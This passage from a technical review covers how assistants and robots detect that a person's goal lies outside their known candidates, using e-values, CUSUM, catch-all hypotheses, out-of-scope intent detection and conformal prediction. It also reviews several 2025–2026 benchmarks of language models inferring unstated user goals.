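A p-value threshold limits the false-alarm rate only if the assistant checks once. Suppose the person is heading for A exactly as the model describes, and the assistant raises an alarm when the number of stray steps has a p-value below 0.05. If it checks only after the twentieth step, it raises a false alarm in 4.8% of walks. If it checks after every step, it raises one within the first twenty steps in 11% of walks, and is certain to raise one eventually if the walk never ends. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) equates repeated checking with *p-hacking*, in which researchers use the results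 to decide when to stop collecting data.

The test by Albrecht and colleagues computes a new p-value at every step, so it has more chances to raise a false alarm as the interaction continues. This problem is easy to miss because the test is highly accurate at each step, but a test that is wrong at only 1% of steps can still raise a false alarm in most long interactions.

*E-values* avoid it. According to *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026), statisticians developed them for work such as clinical trials, where the cost of fixing the number of looks in advance is high. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. For a candidate θ, the assistant can use the ratio between the probability of an action under some alternative, q, and its probability under θ. Multiplying the ratios for successive actions gives a *test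 martingale*:

M = [q(a₁)/p(a₁ | θ)] × [q(a₂)/p(a₂ | θ)] × …

Let q be random stepping. Each step towards C multiplies the ratio against A by 0.25/0.10 = 2.5, and each step towards A multiplies it by 0.25/0.70 = 0.36. If the person is heading for A, these steps have probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, so the average factor is exactly 1.

M is like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and bets against A at the odds that the model for A implies. If that model is true, the bets are fair and the gambler can't expect to profit. *Ville's inequality* states that the probability of ever reaching £20 is then at most 1/20. The assistant can therefore check M after every step and raise an alarm if it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses the same rule to monitor the calibration of deployed prediction models.

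On the walk to C, the ratio against A passes 20 at the fourth step, when it rises from 15.6 to 39.1. The ratio against B grows fivefold with each step and passes 20 at the second. The assistant raises its alarm only when the ratios against *all* candidates exceed 20. If one candidate is exactly right, the ratio against it has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5% however many candidates there are. Extra candidates can delay a correct alarm, though, because the assistant has to reject them too.

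The threshold is somewhat cautious. In this example, the ratio is always between 20 and 50 when it first passes 20, so the true lifetime probability for someone heading for A is between 2% and 5%. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* recommends using simulation to find a less cautious threshold. It also warns that e-values correct for repeated looks over time but not for searching in many places at once. An assistant that watches 100 people could therefore raise about five false alarms.

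The method also works without a probability for every action. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) gives the example of recording only whether a robot ends up closer to an obstacle than predicted. If this is supposed to happen in at most 10% of cases, the assistant can multiply its evidence by 5 each time it happens and by 5/9 each time it doesn't. The average factor is at most 1 as long as the 10% limit holds. Two misses in a row, where the robot ends up closer than predicted both times, are enough for an alarm.

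### What the choice of alternative costs

The false-alarm guarantee holds for any alternative that the assistant chooses before seeing the action. But the alternative determines whether and how soon the assistant notices a missing goal. The table shows how many steps the ratio against A takes to pass 20. D is another unknown goal, in the fourth direction. The "mixed" person takes 60% of their steps towards A and 40% towards C.

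| Alternative | Person walks to C | Person walks to D | Mixed person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random stepping | 4 | 4 | Probably never |
| Heading for C (0.85 towards C, 0.05 elsewhere) | 2 | Never | Probably never |
| Equal mixture of heading for C and for D | 2 | 2 | Probably never |
| 0.50 towards A, 0.40 towards C, 0.05 elsewhere | 3 | Never | About 9 |

The third row relies on the fact that the average of two e-values is also an e-value, as *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) describes. The assistant can therefore run a separate ratio for each alternative and average the results. Averaging delays detection only slightly, because evidence grows exponentially. Even if heading for C were one of a hundred equally weighted alternatives, the average would pass 20 at the fourth step.

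The log of the ratio grows on average by K(p₀, A) − K(p₀, q) nats per step, where K is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, p₀ is the person's true behaviour and q is the alternative. Evidence therefore accumulates only if the alternative predicts the person better than A does. When the alternative is random stepping, it predicts the mixed person worse than A does, so the ratio shrinks on average even though A describes them poorly. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) notes that a valid test of this kind can have no power.

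A very accurate alternative creates the opposite problem, because the guarantee requires one candidate to be exactly right. Suppose someone wants to reach A but steps towards it 65% of the time instead of 70%. An alternative that predicts this perfectly gains only 0.006 nats a step, but after about 500 steps that would be enough to reject the right goal. An alternative that predicts random steps would be very unlikely to lead to that rejection. For long interactions, a deliberately crude alternative may be more useful than an accurate one.

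Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, show how badly the guarantee can fail in practice. They monitored software that continually corrected forecasts on five real datasets, including weather, electricity and traffic. Their test martingale assumes that the order of the forecast errors carries no information. Under that assumption, at most about 7 of 135 runs should have raised a false alarm at the 5% level, but all 135 raised at least one. On artificial data that met the assumption, the same monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs.

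Some of the 135 runs may have contained real changes. But Han and Qu also tested the complete system on artificial data with no change in it, and it raised alarms in all 60 runs. The system's own adjustments had made the errors depend on one another. Its responses to the alarms also increased the forecast error, which became 12 times larger at the worst moment of one run. An assistant faces a similar difficulty if it adapts to a person who adapts to it, although this system was not forecasting people's actions. Han and Qu recommend measuring the deployed system's alarm rate on data without any fault.

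### A person who changes objective midway

Test martingales are slow to react to a late change. If the person takes ten steps towards A and then turns towards C, the ratio against A has already fallen to about 0.00003, and it takes 15 steps towards C to pass 20. The *cumulative-sum* rule, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, discards old evidence in favour of the candidate:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log [ q(a_t) / p(a_t | θ) ])

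The assistant raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold b. S stays at zero while the person walks towards A. If b = log 20, the alarm comes four steps after the person turns, however long they had been walking towards A.

The drawback is that a false alarm will eventually occur, so designers measure the *average time to a false alarm* instead of the probability of ever having one. With b = log 20, someone who keeps heading for A as modelled triggers the first false alarm after about 115 steps on average. Raising b to log 100 increases the delay in detecting a real change from four steps to six, but extends the average time to a false alarm to about 700 steps. In general, the delay grows in proportion to b, while the time to a false alarm grows exponentially with b.

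*Autonomous Hamiltonian certification and changepoint detection* (2026) cites Lorden's 1971 proof that, in the limit of rare false alarms, no rule with the same average time to a false alarm has a shorter worst-case delay. The paper also explains that the reset to zero is necessary because, without it, the delay in detecting a late change can be infinite, even though the average time to a false alarm can be infinite too.

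With several candidate goals, the assistant can go wrong by using every step. Suppose the person turns from A to B after ten steps. Four steps later the sum against A passes log 20, but the sum against B is also high because the first ten steps counted against B, so the assistant could wrongly conclude that no known goal fits. The last time the sum against A was zero is an estimate of when the person turned, and the assistant should consider only the steps since then. B explains those four steps well. If the person had turned towards C instead, neither A nor B would explain them.

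In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) built a cooking robot that infers a change of goal without using probabilities. The robot keeps several subsets of the person's past actions, each of which could belong to a single recipe. If none of these subsets fits any recipe after a new action, the robot infers that the person has switched recipes. In simulations with 870 pairs of recipes, it identified the new recipe sooner than a Bayesian method designed for changing goals. In a demonstration with one of the researchers, it detected a switch from a smoothie to a parfait when the researcher put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender.

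Ghose and colleagues assume that the new goal is always one of the robot's 30 recipes. When no known goal fits the person's actions, the robot therefore takes this as evidence that they have switched to another known goal. It could mistake someone cooking a dish outside the 30 for someone who keeps changing their mind.

### Detectors for failing traffic predictions

Researchers have tested sequential detectors mostly on software that predicts the paths of nearby vehicles. These detectors monitor the prediction error, which is the distance between the predicted and actual paths, so they work with any predictor. In *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su (2025) found that this error alternates between a low and a high level even in ordinary traffic. A single CUSUM (cumulative sum) can therefore signal a failure when traffic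 is only busy, so they estimate the current error level at each step and keep a separate sum and threshold for each level.

In simulations where the error switched levels in a realistic way, their detector flagged a failure after 11.2 steps, compared with 18.7 for an ordinary CUSUM. It also ran for about 2,200 steps before a false alarm, compared with about 1,200 for the CUSUM.

They also varied how much the detector knew about the errors that follow a failure. The delay was 8.2 steps with full knowledge, 9.1 with only the mean and variance, and 12.4 when the detector only assumed that errors would rise by a fixed amount. The false-alarm rate stayed at about 0.035. By Guo and Su's definition, that is about one false alarm every 29 steps, far too many for a car that brakes at every alarm.

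The newer detector that Guo and Su (2026) present in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* doesn't need specific assumptions about errors after a failure. It compares pairs of consecutive errors with pairs from normal driving and adds up the differences, as CUSUM does. Its average delay was 17.5 steps, against 26.9 to 59.4 for five other methods. The ranking is more informative than the numbers, because the paper gives the time to a false alarm as "about 2" without a unit, and the algorithm it describes decides only once every 50 errors, which is hard to reconcile with a delay of 17.5 steps. In a comparison with a CUSUM that assumed a suitable rise in errors, the delays were almost equal, at 16.7 and 16.4 steps.

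When its threshold was low enough to catch 95% of failures, the detector also flagged 24% of normal driving on motorways, 31% in mixed city traffic and 39% in dense, unstructured traffic. The best of the other methods flagged 36%, 43% and 51%.

In both papers, Guo and Su created the failures by shifting recorded vehicle paths slightly from a chosen moment on. In the later paper, shifts averaging half a metre more than doubled the prediction error. This method gives an exact time from which to measure the delay, but the shifted paths do not come from drivers with a new objective. Someone who calmly drives to an unlisted destination may produce a much smaller rise in error, and the detectors would then respond later or not at all.

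## Including an answer for "none of the known goals"

A doctor who is considering three diseases can add a fourth possibility, "some disease I haven't thought of", and give it a probability like the others. Statisticians and philosophers call this a *catch-all hypothesis*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's medical example, the catch-all shrinks when researchers identify a new disease, because that disease becomes a hypothesis of its own.

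For an assistant, the catch-all is the hypothesis that the person wants something outside Θ. Adding it lets the posterior represent doubt about all the known goals at once, which the posteriors in the earlier examples could not. But Bayes' rule needs a likelihood for every hypothesis, and "something else" makes no definite prediction.

### A penny under "something else"

Statisticians argued about this difficulty in a discussion published in 1962, which *G.A. Barnard's 105th Birthday* (2020) reproduces. George Barnard objected that probabilities add up to one only if the list of hypotheses is complete, and that nobody can list everything that might explain a set of data. Leonard Savage replied that one can always complete the list by adding "something else". Barnard then asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else". His question has no answer, because "something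 else" covers both a penny with two heads and one with two tails.

Savage admitted that this probability was "particularly vague", but thought the catch-all was workable for anyone who could honestly call it improbable. That may suit a scientist who wants to compare the named hypotheses, but not an assistant, which adds the catch-all to find out when it has become probable.

Dennis Lindley preferred to treat every posterior as conditional on the list of hypotheses and to add new ones when somebody thinks of them. Barnard replied that posteriors based on different lists are hard to compare. A probability of one third from one list need not justify the same action as one third from another. An assistant that acts whenever its most probable goal passes 0.9 has this problem, because 0.9 means less on a hastily written list of two goals than on a carefully checked list of fifty.

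### The walker with a third answer

In practice, a designer has to assume a form for the missing likelihood, and the simplest is uniform. Suppose the assistant in the four-direction example gives the catch-all a prior of 1% and splits the rest equally between A and B. It assumes that someone who wants neither A nor B steps in each direction with probability 0.25. The person again walks towards C.

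| Steps towards C | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of the catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.645 | 0.322 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.694 | 0.087 | 0.219 |
| 4 | 0.540 | 0.034 | 0.426 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.010 | 0.657 |
| 10 | 0.005 | less than 0.001 | 0.995 |

The assistant at first becomes more confident in A, as it did without the catch-all. But every step multiplies the odds of the catch-all against A by 0.25/0.10 = 2.5, and the catch-all overtakes A at the fifth step. The catch-all's prior has only a modest effect on the timing. With a prior of 10%, the catch-all overtakes A at the second step, and with a prior of 0.1%, at the seventh.

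This is the same arithmetic as inferring β, where β = 0 also stood for random stepping. But an assistant that infers β concludes that it can't predict the person, while one with a catch-all concludes that the person wants something else. The steps alone support both conclusions equally well.

The stipulated likelihood matters far more than the prior. The next table compares four versions of "something else" on two walks, with the prior fixed at 1%. The second walk is the one from the section on predictive checks, with six steps towards A and four towards C.

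| What the catch-all assumes | Overtakes A on the walk to C | Its probability after ten steps towards C | Its probability after six steps to A and four to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four directions equally likely | At step 5 | 0.995 | 0.002 |
| Twelve possible actions equally likely | Never | 0.003 | Almost 0 |
| The person heads for C or for an unknown goal in the fourth direction (0.85 towards it, 0.05 elsewhere) | At step 3 | Almost 1 | Almost 0 |
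| The person takes the four directions at fixed rates, and every set of rates is equally likely | At step 3 | Almost 1 | 0.03 |

In the second row, the assistant's list of actions also includes eight things that a walking person rarely does, such as sitting down, and the models for A and B give these almost no probability. A uniform catch-all then assigns only 1/12, or 0.083, to a step towards C. That is less than the 0.10 it has under A, so each step makes the catch-all less probable relative to A, although the person's behaviour hasn't changed. A uniform catch-all depends on how the designer divided behaviour into actions, so it isn't neutral.

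The catch-all in the last row can adapt to almost any steady habit, but this flexibility has a drawback. Suppose the person walks to A without any stray steps. The model for A predicts three stray steps in ten, while the catch-all adapts to the straight walk and fits it better and better as the walk goes on. At the 37th step the catch-all overtakes the model for A, and the assistant would conclude that the person wants something other than A because they are walking to A too directly.

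The predictive check on steps towards C flagged the mixed walk, but none of the four versions gives much weight to a missing goal there. A catch-all detects a departure only if its own likelihood describes it better than the known goals do.

### Leaving the numbers open

Any probability given to the catch-all is arbitrary, so some philosophers don't assign one. In 1970 Abner Shimony proposed a catch-all as a way for scientists to stay open-minded. He thought experience justified a fairly high prior for it, because the right theory has often been one nobody had yet conceived, but he advised against giving it a definite value.

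Wenmackers and Romeijn later formalized this idea in a method they call *open-minded Bayesianism*. They write the prior of the catch-all as an unknown τ and its likelihood as an unknown x. Neither affects the ratio between the probabilities of two named hypotheses, so after ten steps towards C the assistant can still calculate that A is 1,024 times as probable as B, but it can't calculate the probability of A itself.

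When someone thinks of a new hypothesis, the method gives it part of the catch-all's prior and applies Bayes' rule to the evidence already collected. For example, a food inspector tests five dishes from a kitchen and finds all five infected. This result has a probability of one in ten billion if the kitchen is clean and about 3 in 10,000 if it is dirty, so she is almost certain that it is dirty. Then she realizes that the test strips may be contaminated, which would make all five positive results certain. If contaminated strips and a dirty kitchen have equal priors, contaminated strips come out 3,125 times as probable.

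An assistant could treat the walker in the same way. If somebody suggests C after ten steps, with a probability of 0.85 for each step towards it, the steps already recorded have a likelihood of about 0.2 under C and one in ten billion under A, so the assistant immediately favours C. But an assistant that invents goals after the fact can always find one that fits, such as "wants to take exactly these ten steps". *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that this is a problem for Wenmackers and Romeijn's rule. In ordinary Bayesian inference, predictions are guaranteed to come to match those of the true hypothesis once it is on the list, but under their rule an endless supply of tailor-made false hypotheses can prevent this.

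The remedy in that paper is to start a newly added goal at its prior probability and update it only on later observations. If C is added at 1% after the tenth step and A has the other 99%, C becomes more probable than A three steps later. That delay seems acceptable for protection against invented goals, although three more steps may be too many if the person is about to reach a staircase.

Open-minded Bayesianism gives the assistant a procedure to follow once somebody has named a new goal, but no way to decide when to start looking for one, because the probability of the catch-all stays unknown. Wenmackers and Romeijn treat that decision as external to their model and suggest that very low likelihoods under all the named hypotheses may prompt it. An assistant would still need one of the checks from the previous sections to trigger the search.

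### Requests that a voice assistant can't handle

Developers of voice assistants and chatbots face a practical version of this problem. Their software sorts each request into an *intent*, such as checking a bank balance or setting an alarm, but some requests don't match any intent it supports. Detecting these requests is called *out-of-scope detection*.

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a widely used test now known as CLINC150. It contains 22,500 requests covering 150 intents in ten areas, including banking, travel and cooking, and 1,200 requests that fit none of those intents. Crowd workers wrote the requests, so the out-of-scope ones resemble what people might ask such a system.

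They tried two main ways of rejecting out-of-scope requests. The first trained the classifier on examples of such requests, treating "none of these" as a 151st intent. The second rejected any request for which the classifier's highest confidence fell below a threshold. BERT, a language model Google had released the year before, classified about 97% of the supported requests correctly when trained with the extra class, but recognised only about 40% of the out-of-scope ones. With a threshold, it recognised just over half of the out-of-scope requests and was slightly less accurate on the supported ones.

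In the walker example, the likelihood of the catch-all was stipulated. Training examples allow it to be learned instead, but the learned likelihood describes the kinds of "something else" that the developers happened to collect. The threshold relies on confidences that sum to one over the known intents, and in the walker example a posterior of this kind put 0.999 on goal A when the person was walking to C.

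Language models much newer than BERT can be given "none of the above" as one more line in their instructions, but researchers don't always include it. In the goal-recognition tests by Gusmão and colleagues, the models could express doubt by spreading their scores over several goals, but they could not reject the whole list. In a block-stacking task with a tenth of the actions visible, GPT-5.4 ranked an average of about six out of twenty goals joint first, and the correct goal was among them in 53% of problems.

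### A robot planner with "an option not listed here"

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) gave a robot planner such an answer in *Robots That Ask For Help*. Their system, KnowNo, has a language model propose several next actions for an instruction, adds "an option not listed here", and then asks the model which option is right. If someone says to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter, the options include microwaving either bowl.

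KnowNo uses *conformal prediction* to decide when the model's confidence is high enough. This method turns confidence scores into a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate, without assuming that the scores are accurate probabilities. Suppose the designer wants a rate of 90% and has 99 practice scenarios in which a person has marked the right option:

1. For each scenario, compute a score equal to 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option.
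2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Say it is 0.85.
3. In a new scenario, keep every option in which the model has a confidence of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15.

If the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl, 0.25 to the metal bowl and less than 0.15 to everything else, two options remain and the robot asks. If only one remains, the robot carries it out, unless it is "an option not listed here". The robot can't carry that out, so it has to ask.

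The guarantee holds if the new scenario is drawn in the same way as the 99 practice ones, because its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the set contains the right option.

Adding the extra answer ensures that a right option always exists, so the argument holds even if the planner's list is incomplete. But the practice scenarios must resemble the new ones, including in how often the list omits the right action, so the guarantee doesn't cover a robot that is calibrated in a test kitchen and then used in a garage. KnowNo's guarantee about completing tasks also assumes that the person answers correctly when asked.

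The 90% target is an average over all scenarios, so the planner can meet it without ever handling missing goals correctly. Suppose the right action is missing from the list in 5% of scenarios. The planner could drop "an option not listed here" from its set in all of them, act on a wrong option each time, and still meet the target if it made few mistakes elsewhere. A designer who cares about missing goals would have to calibrate on them separately, using a collection of practice scenarios in which the right action is missing.

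### Letting a language model write the list

An assistant can try to name the unknown goal instead of reserving a place for it. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) describes a system in which a language model edits the list of goals during a conversation. The model adds goals that the person's remarks suggest and removes those it rates as unlikely, undesirable or unsafe. The system keeps a probability for each goal on the current list.

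*Open-Universe Assistance Games* (2025) formally describes this setting. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant pursue the same goal, but only the person knows what it is. In the "open-universe" version, the assistant has to reason about a range of possible goals that is unbounded and can change during the interaction.

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) presents BALI, a method that uses a person's actions to work out what an ambiguous instruction meant and asks a question only when it needs to. The robot doesn't know the set of possible goals, which may be infinite. In the open-ended tests, BALI did significantly better than methods that used only words or only actions, and better than an earlier method that inferred goals from dialogue.

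The assistant compares only the goals that the language model has proposed so far, even if the range of possible goals is infinite, and a model tends to propose common ones. If each proposal has a 1% chance of being the right goal, independently of the others, twenty proposals will all miss it 82% of the time, and a hundred will all miss it 37% of the time. If the assistant then rescales the probabilities of its twenty goals to sum to one, it leaves no probability for any other goal, just as it would with a fixed list, so generated lists need a catch-all too.

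A goal can also be on the list but have too low a prior to matter. Suppose the walker's assistant considers a million goals besides A, and gives A a prior of one half and C a prior of one in a million. If someone heading for C takes each step towards it with probability 0.85, A is still about 7,000 times as probable as C after two steps, and C overtakes A after seven. That is fast enough for someone crossing a hall, but a person who makes one request to a chatbot provides far less evidence.

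Removing unlikely goals is riskier still, because a removed goal can't regain probability unless the language model proposes it again. The model also proposes goals after seeing the person's behaviour, so it can produce explanations tailored to that behaviour, which undermine open-minded Bayesianism. Asking it for goals before showing it the latest actions, then scoring the goals on those actions, would reduce this risk.

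### Do language models notice goals that a user has not stated?

Three sets of experiments from 2026 tested how language models handle requests that don't fully reveal what the user wants. The experiments differ in how far the right answer is from the information the model is given.

*GIST-CMTF* (Babu and Shukla, 2026) studied requests with several possible meanings, such as "Take care of this email", which could mean summarising it, drafting a reply or archiving it. The method lists candidate goals with a confidence for each, and asks the user when the best candidate's confidence is low or too close to the second best's. Babu and Shukla tested it with seven language models on 120 simulated office tasks, comparing it with a version that always pursued the best candidate.

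On the 40 ambiguous tasks, the version that never checked for ambiguity pursued a wrong goal in 46.8% of runs. With the new method, the assistant did so in 2.1% of runs and asked a question in 97.5%. Over all 120 tasks, wrong goals fell from 19.4% to 2.5%. But it also asked a question in 16.8% of runs where the request was already clear.

These tests cover only ambiguity among a controlled set of candidate goals, and Babu and Shukla acknowledge that their evaluation doesn't fully address goals outside that set. Their rule probably wouldn't help with such goals. On the walk to C, an assistant without a catch-all soon becomes almost certain of A, so under the rule it would go ahead.

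Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested goals that a person leaves out because they misjudge the system. In their example, someone asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent and expects it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot pays at once from the current account, which triggers overdraft fees.

The researchers built 500 planning problems in five standard domains, such as stacking blocks and steering rovers. In each problem, the person had two to six goals, and they hid some of these goals from the robot. The person also had a few false beliefs about the starting situation. A language model received the robot's goals, both views of the situation and the plan the person expected the robot to follow. It had to name all the person's goals.

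In the first experiment, the models answered immediately. In the second, they first questioned another language model, DeepSeek, which knew the goals and played the person. The table gives the percentage of problems in which a model named every hidden goal and no wrong ones, with the final question worded the same way in both experiments.

| Domain | Gemma-4-26B, no questions | Gemma-4-26B, after questions | Qwen3.5-27B, no questions | Qwen3.5-27B, after questions |
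|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 18 | 55 | 27 | 35 |
| Children's snacks | 24 | 32 | 25 | 22 |
| Deliveries | 32 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| Rovers | 29 | 39 | 56 | 52 |
| Satellites | 8 | 9 | 15 | 16 |

Asking helped Gemma in every domain, though only barely in the satellite domain, and made little difference to Qwen outside the blocks domain. One reason may be that the answers led the models to include too many goals. The share of responses that included goals the person didn't have rose from 11% to 36% for Qwen and from 17% to 33% for Gemma. DeepSeek was also an unreliable stand-in for a person. It often listed the goals outright, which left little to infer, and at other times added false information.

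Sikes and Sreedharan report that none of the models in the first experiment asked a question unprompted. But the instructions told the models to name the goals, so this is weak evidence of what they would do in an ordinary conversation.

The hidden goals were missing from the robot's instructions but were still in the hypothesis space, in the sense used here. Every hidden goal was part of the final situation in the person's expected plan, and the model had the vocabulary to describe it. If that situation contained twelve facts, the right answer would be one of 4,096 possible selections from them. The problem is therefore ambiguity, as in the email tasks, but with many more candidates.

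*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested requests that rest on a mistake. For example, a programmer sees an error about a missing package and asks an assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different software environment. No reading of the request solves the problem, so the assistant has to look beyond it.

A language model wrote the test's 390 cases of this kind from existing datasets about software, education, culture and personal preferences. Another model scored each solution against a checklist. Ruan and colleagues first asked the models only for a solution, then asked them to work out the user's beliefs and background and use them in the solution. They also varied how much of the earlier interaction the models could see. The table shows the average percentage of checklist points that solutions received, with the four subjects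 weighted equally.

| Model | Solution only | With the user's beliefs inferred | The same, after ten turns of interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 37 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 | 38 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | 48 | 62 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 31 | 62 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 | 16 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 5 | 11 | 28 |

The largest improvement comes from seeing more of the interaction. Some of the low scores in the first two columns may reflect a lack of evidence, since a single request doesn't always reveal the mistake behind it. The prompt about beliefs also hints that something may be wrong with the request. Every case contains a mistaken belief, so a model that doubted all its users would score well, and the test can't measure how often it would annoy users who were right.

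BASIS comes closest to testing an absent goal, because the model gets no list of candidates and the useful answer lies outside the request. But in the example, the programmer's underlying goal, a program that runs, is easy to guess, and the model mainly has to discover that the user is wrong about the world. None of the three tests removes the user's true goal from a list of candidates, as Anschel and Keren did with their simulated walkers, and measures how often a model answers "none of these".

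Ruan and colleagues also examined 100 real conversations between programmers and coding agents, each longer than eight turns. Experts judged that 47 began with instructions that were incomplete, incorrect or both. In 22 of these, the agent followed the instructions as given. In nine, it discovered the problem and acted on it. In the remaining 16, it asked for clarification but stayed within the user's mistaken view of the problem, much like an assistant asking someone on the way to C whether they prefer A or B.

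## Telling a missing objective from a noisy person or a wrong model of people

All the methods so far look for behaviour that the known candidates predict badly. A missing objective can cause this, but so can other faults, because no candidate predicts behaviour by itself. To compute a likelihood, the assistant also needs a model of how people choose, a list of the actions open to the person, and a correct view of what happened. A low likelihood shows that something in this combination is wrong, but not what. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a low β can result from either a missing objective or a Boltzmann model that describes people badly, and that their method can't distinguish between the two.

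### Five explanations for one walk

Consider again the ten steps towards C, observed by an assistant that knows only goals A and B.

| Explanation | What is happening | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing objective | The person wants to reach C. | They head for C from other starting points too, and stay when they get there. |
| Clumsy or mistaken person | The person wants A but thinks it is where C is. | They turn back at C, or as soon as they see where A is. (Mere clumsiness would produce stray steps in all directions, and fewer with practice.) |
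| Wrong model of how people choose | The person wants A but always takes a familiar route, which starts towards C. | They make the same detour when the assistant already knows that they want A. |
| Wrong beliefs about the person's options | The person wants A, but a locked door blocks the direct way. | Other people going to A make the same detour, and it stops once someone unlocks the door. |
| Faulty perception | The person is walking to A, but the assistant's camera points the wrong way. | A second sensor disagrees, and everyone seems to veer in the same direction. |

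The ten steps can't separate these explanations. Suppose someone who wants C and someone who mistakes C for A both step towards C with probability 0.70. The record then has a likelihood of 0.028 under both explanations, and the odds between them stay where the assistant set them beforehand. What the person does at C is more informative. If 90% of people who want C stay there and 90% of those who were mistaken leave, a departure multiplies the odds of a mistake by nine. (Asking the person may be quicker still, as a later section describes.)

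### A known feature that happens to fit

Bobu and colleagues report two cases in which their method gave a misleading or unclear result. In both, 12 people guided the arm holding the coffee cup, and the robot's model included the same three features as before: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

In one case, people had to keep the cup away from their bodies, for which the robot had no feature. The instruction was the same as in the earlier test, where β stayed low, but the person started in a different position, and some paths that avoided the body also stayed well clear of the laptop. From one of these paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to avoid the laptop. Other people took the shortest way round their bodies and ignored the laptop. From one such path, the robot favoured none of the weightings and put most of the probability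 on the lowest values of β. With all 12 demonstrations combined, confidence was still low, though somewhat higher for avoiding the laptop.

A robot that had seen only a path from the first group would have missed the gap. Bobu and colleagues consider this result reasonable, because the robot either finds a substitute feature that works or has low confidence. But the substitute works only while avoiding the laptop also means avoiding the person. Once someone puts the laptop away, the robot has no reason to keep the coffee away from the person. Moving the laptop before the next demonstration would also be a good test, because a person who still makes the same detour was not avoiding the laptop.

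### A known feature that people find hard to demonstrate

In the other case, people had to keep the cup close to the table, and the robot did have a feature for this, which added up the cup's distance from the table at every point along the path. The best path by this measure drops to the table at once and then runs just above it, but most people lowered the cup gradually. For a ten-point path that starts one metre above the table, dropping at once gives a total of about 1 metre and lowering the cup evenly gives 5, although both paths end in the same place.

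A single demonstration therefore gave only some support to several weightings that favoured the table. All 12 demonstrations together identified the correct weighting, with a reasonably high β. A robot with a strict threshold could have raised a false alarm after one demonstration.

More demonstrations strengthened the right answer here, whereas they lowered β further in the earlier test with the missing feature. An assistant could use this difference to tell a hard task from a missing objective, but only cautiously, because most people departed from the ideal path in the same way, so their departures were not random errors that cancel out. They may have wanted a smooth descent as well as a low cup, and what looked like poor skill may have been a preference the researchers hadn't asked for.

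### Why a richer hypothesis space hides the gap

Adding features or goals makes a missing objective less likely, but it also makes the remaining gaps harder to detect. Suppose an assistant considers four distant goals, one in each direction, and expects someone heading for one of them to step towards it with probability 0.70 and in each other direction with probability 0.10. The person is actually a guard who patrols a square, taking ten steps along each side, so no single goal describes what they are doing.

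| Sides walked so far | How well the best goal explains the record, compared with random stepping |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 times better |
| 2 | 3 times better |
| 3 | 3,000 times worse |
| 4 | 29 million times worse |

Each side of the patrol fits some goal very well, so the comparison with random stepping reveals a problem only after the assistant has seen a third side. An assistant that knew only A and B could have noticed the problem after ten steps if it had first seen the guard walking towards C. If the richer model also lets people change their goal, it can explain the whole patrol as four separate trips, and the comparison will never reveal that an objective is missing.

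Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem with expressive hypothesis spaces. Repeating the same input doesn't solve it, because a hundred walks along the first side would all fit the same goal. The robot needs varied input, but Bobu and colleagues leave open how to get it.

### Options that the person did not have

A choice is evidence of a preference only relative to the alternatives. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about the *choice set*, the options the person chose from. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging and never notices a cheaper, plainer packet that contains more. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

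If the person chooses an option outside the choice set the robot assumes, that choice immediately shows that the set is wrong. The error is much harder to detect when the set includes an option the person never had, because the robot treats that option as one the person rejected.

Suppose someone who dislikes walking must choose between routes of 300 and 400 metres because the shorter ones are closed. They take the 300-metre route. The robot believes the options were 100, 200 and 300 metres. It compares two candidate objectives, one that subtracts 1 point for every 100 metres walked and one that adds 1 point, and sets β to 1.

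| Choice set | Probability of the choice if the person dislikes walking | Probability of the choice if they like walking | Posterior on "likes walking" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 200 or 300 metres (the robot's belief) | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| 300 or 400 metres (the truth) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The robot infers the opposite of the truth, and inferring β wouldn't reveal the error, because the wrong objective gives the choice a probability of 0.67, twice what it would be if the person picked at random among the three routes.

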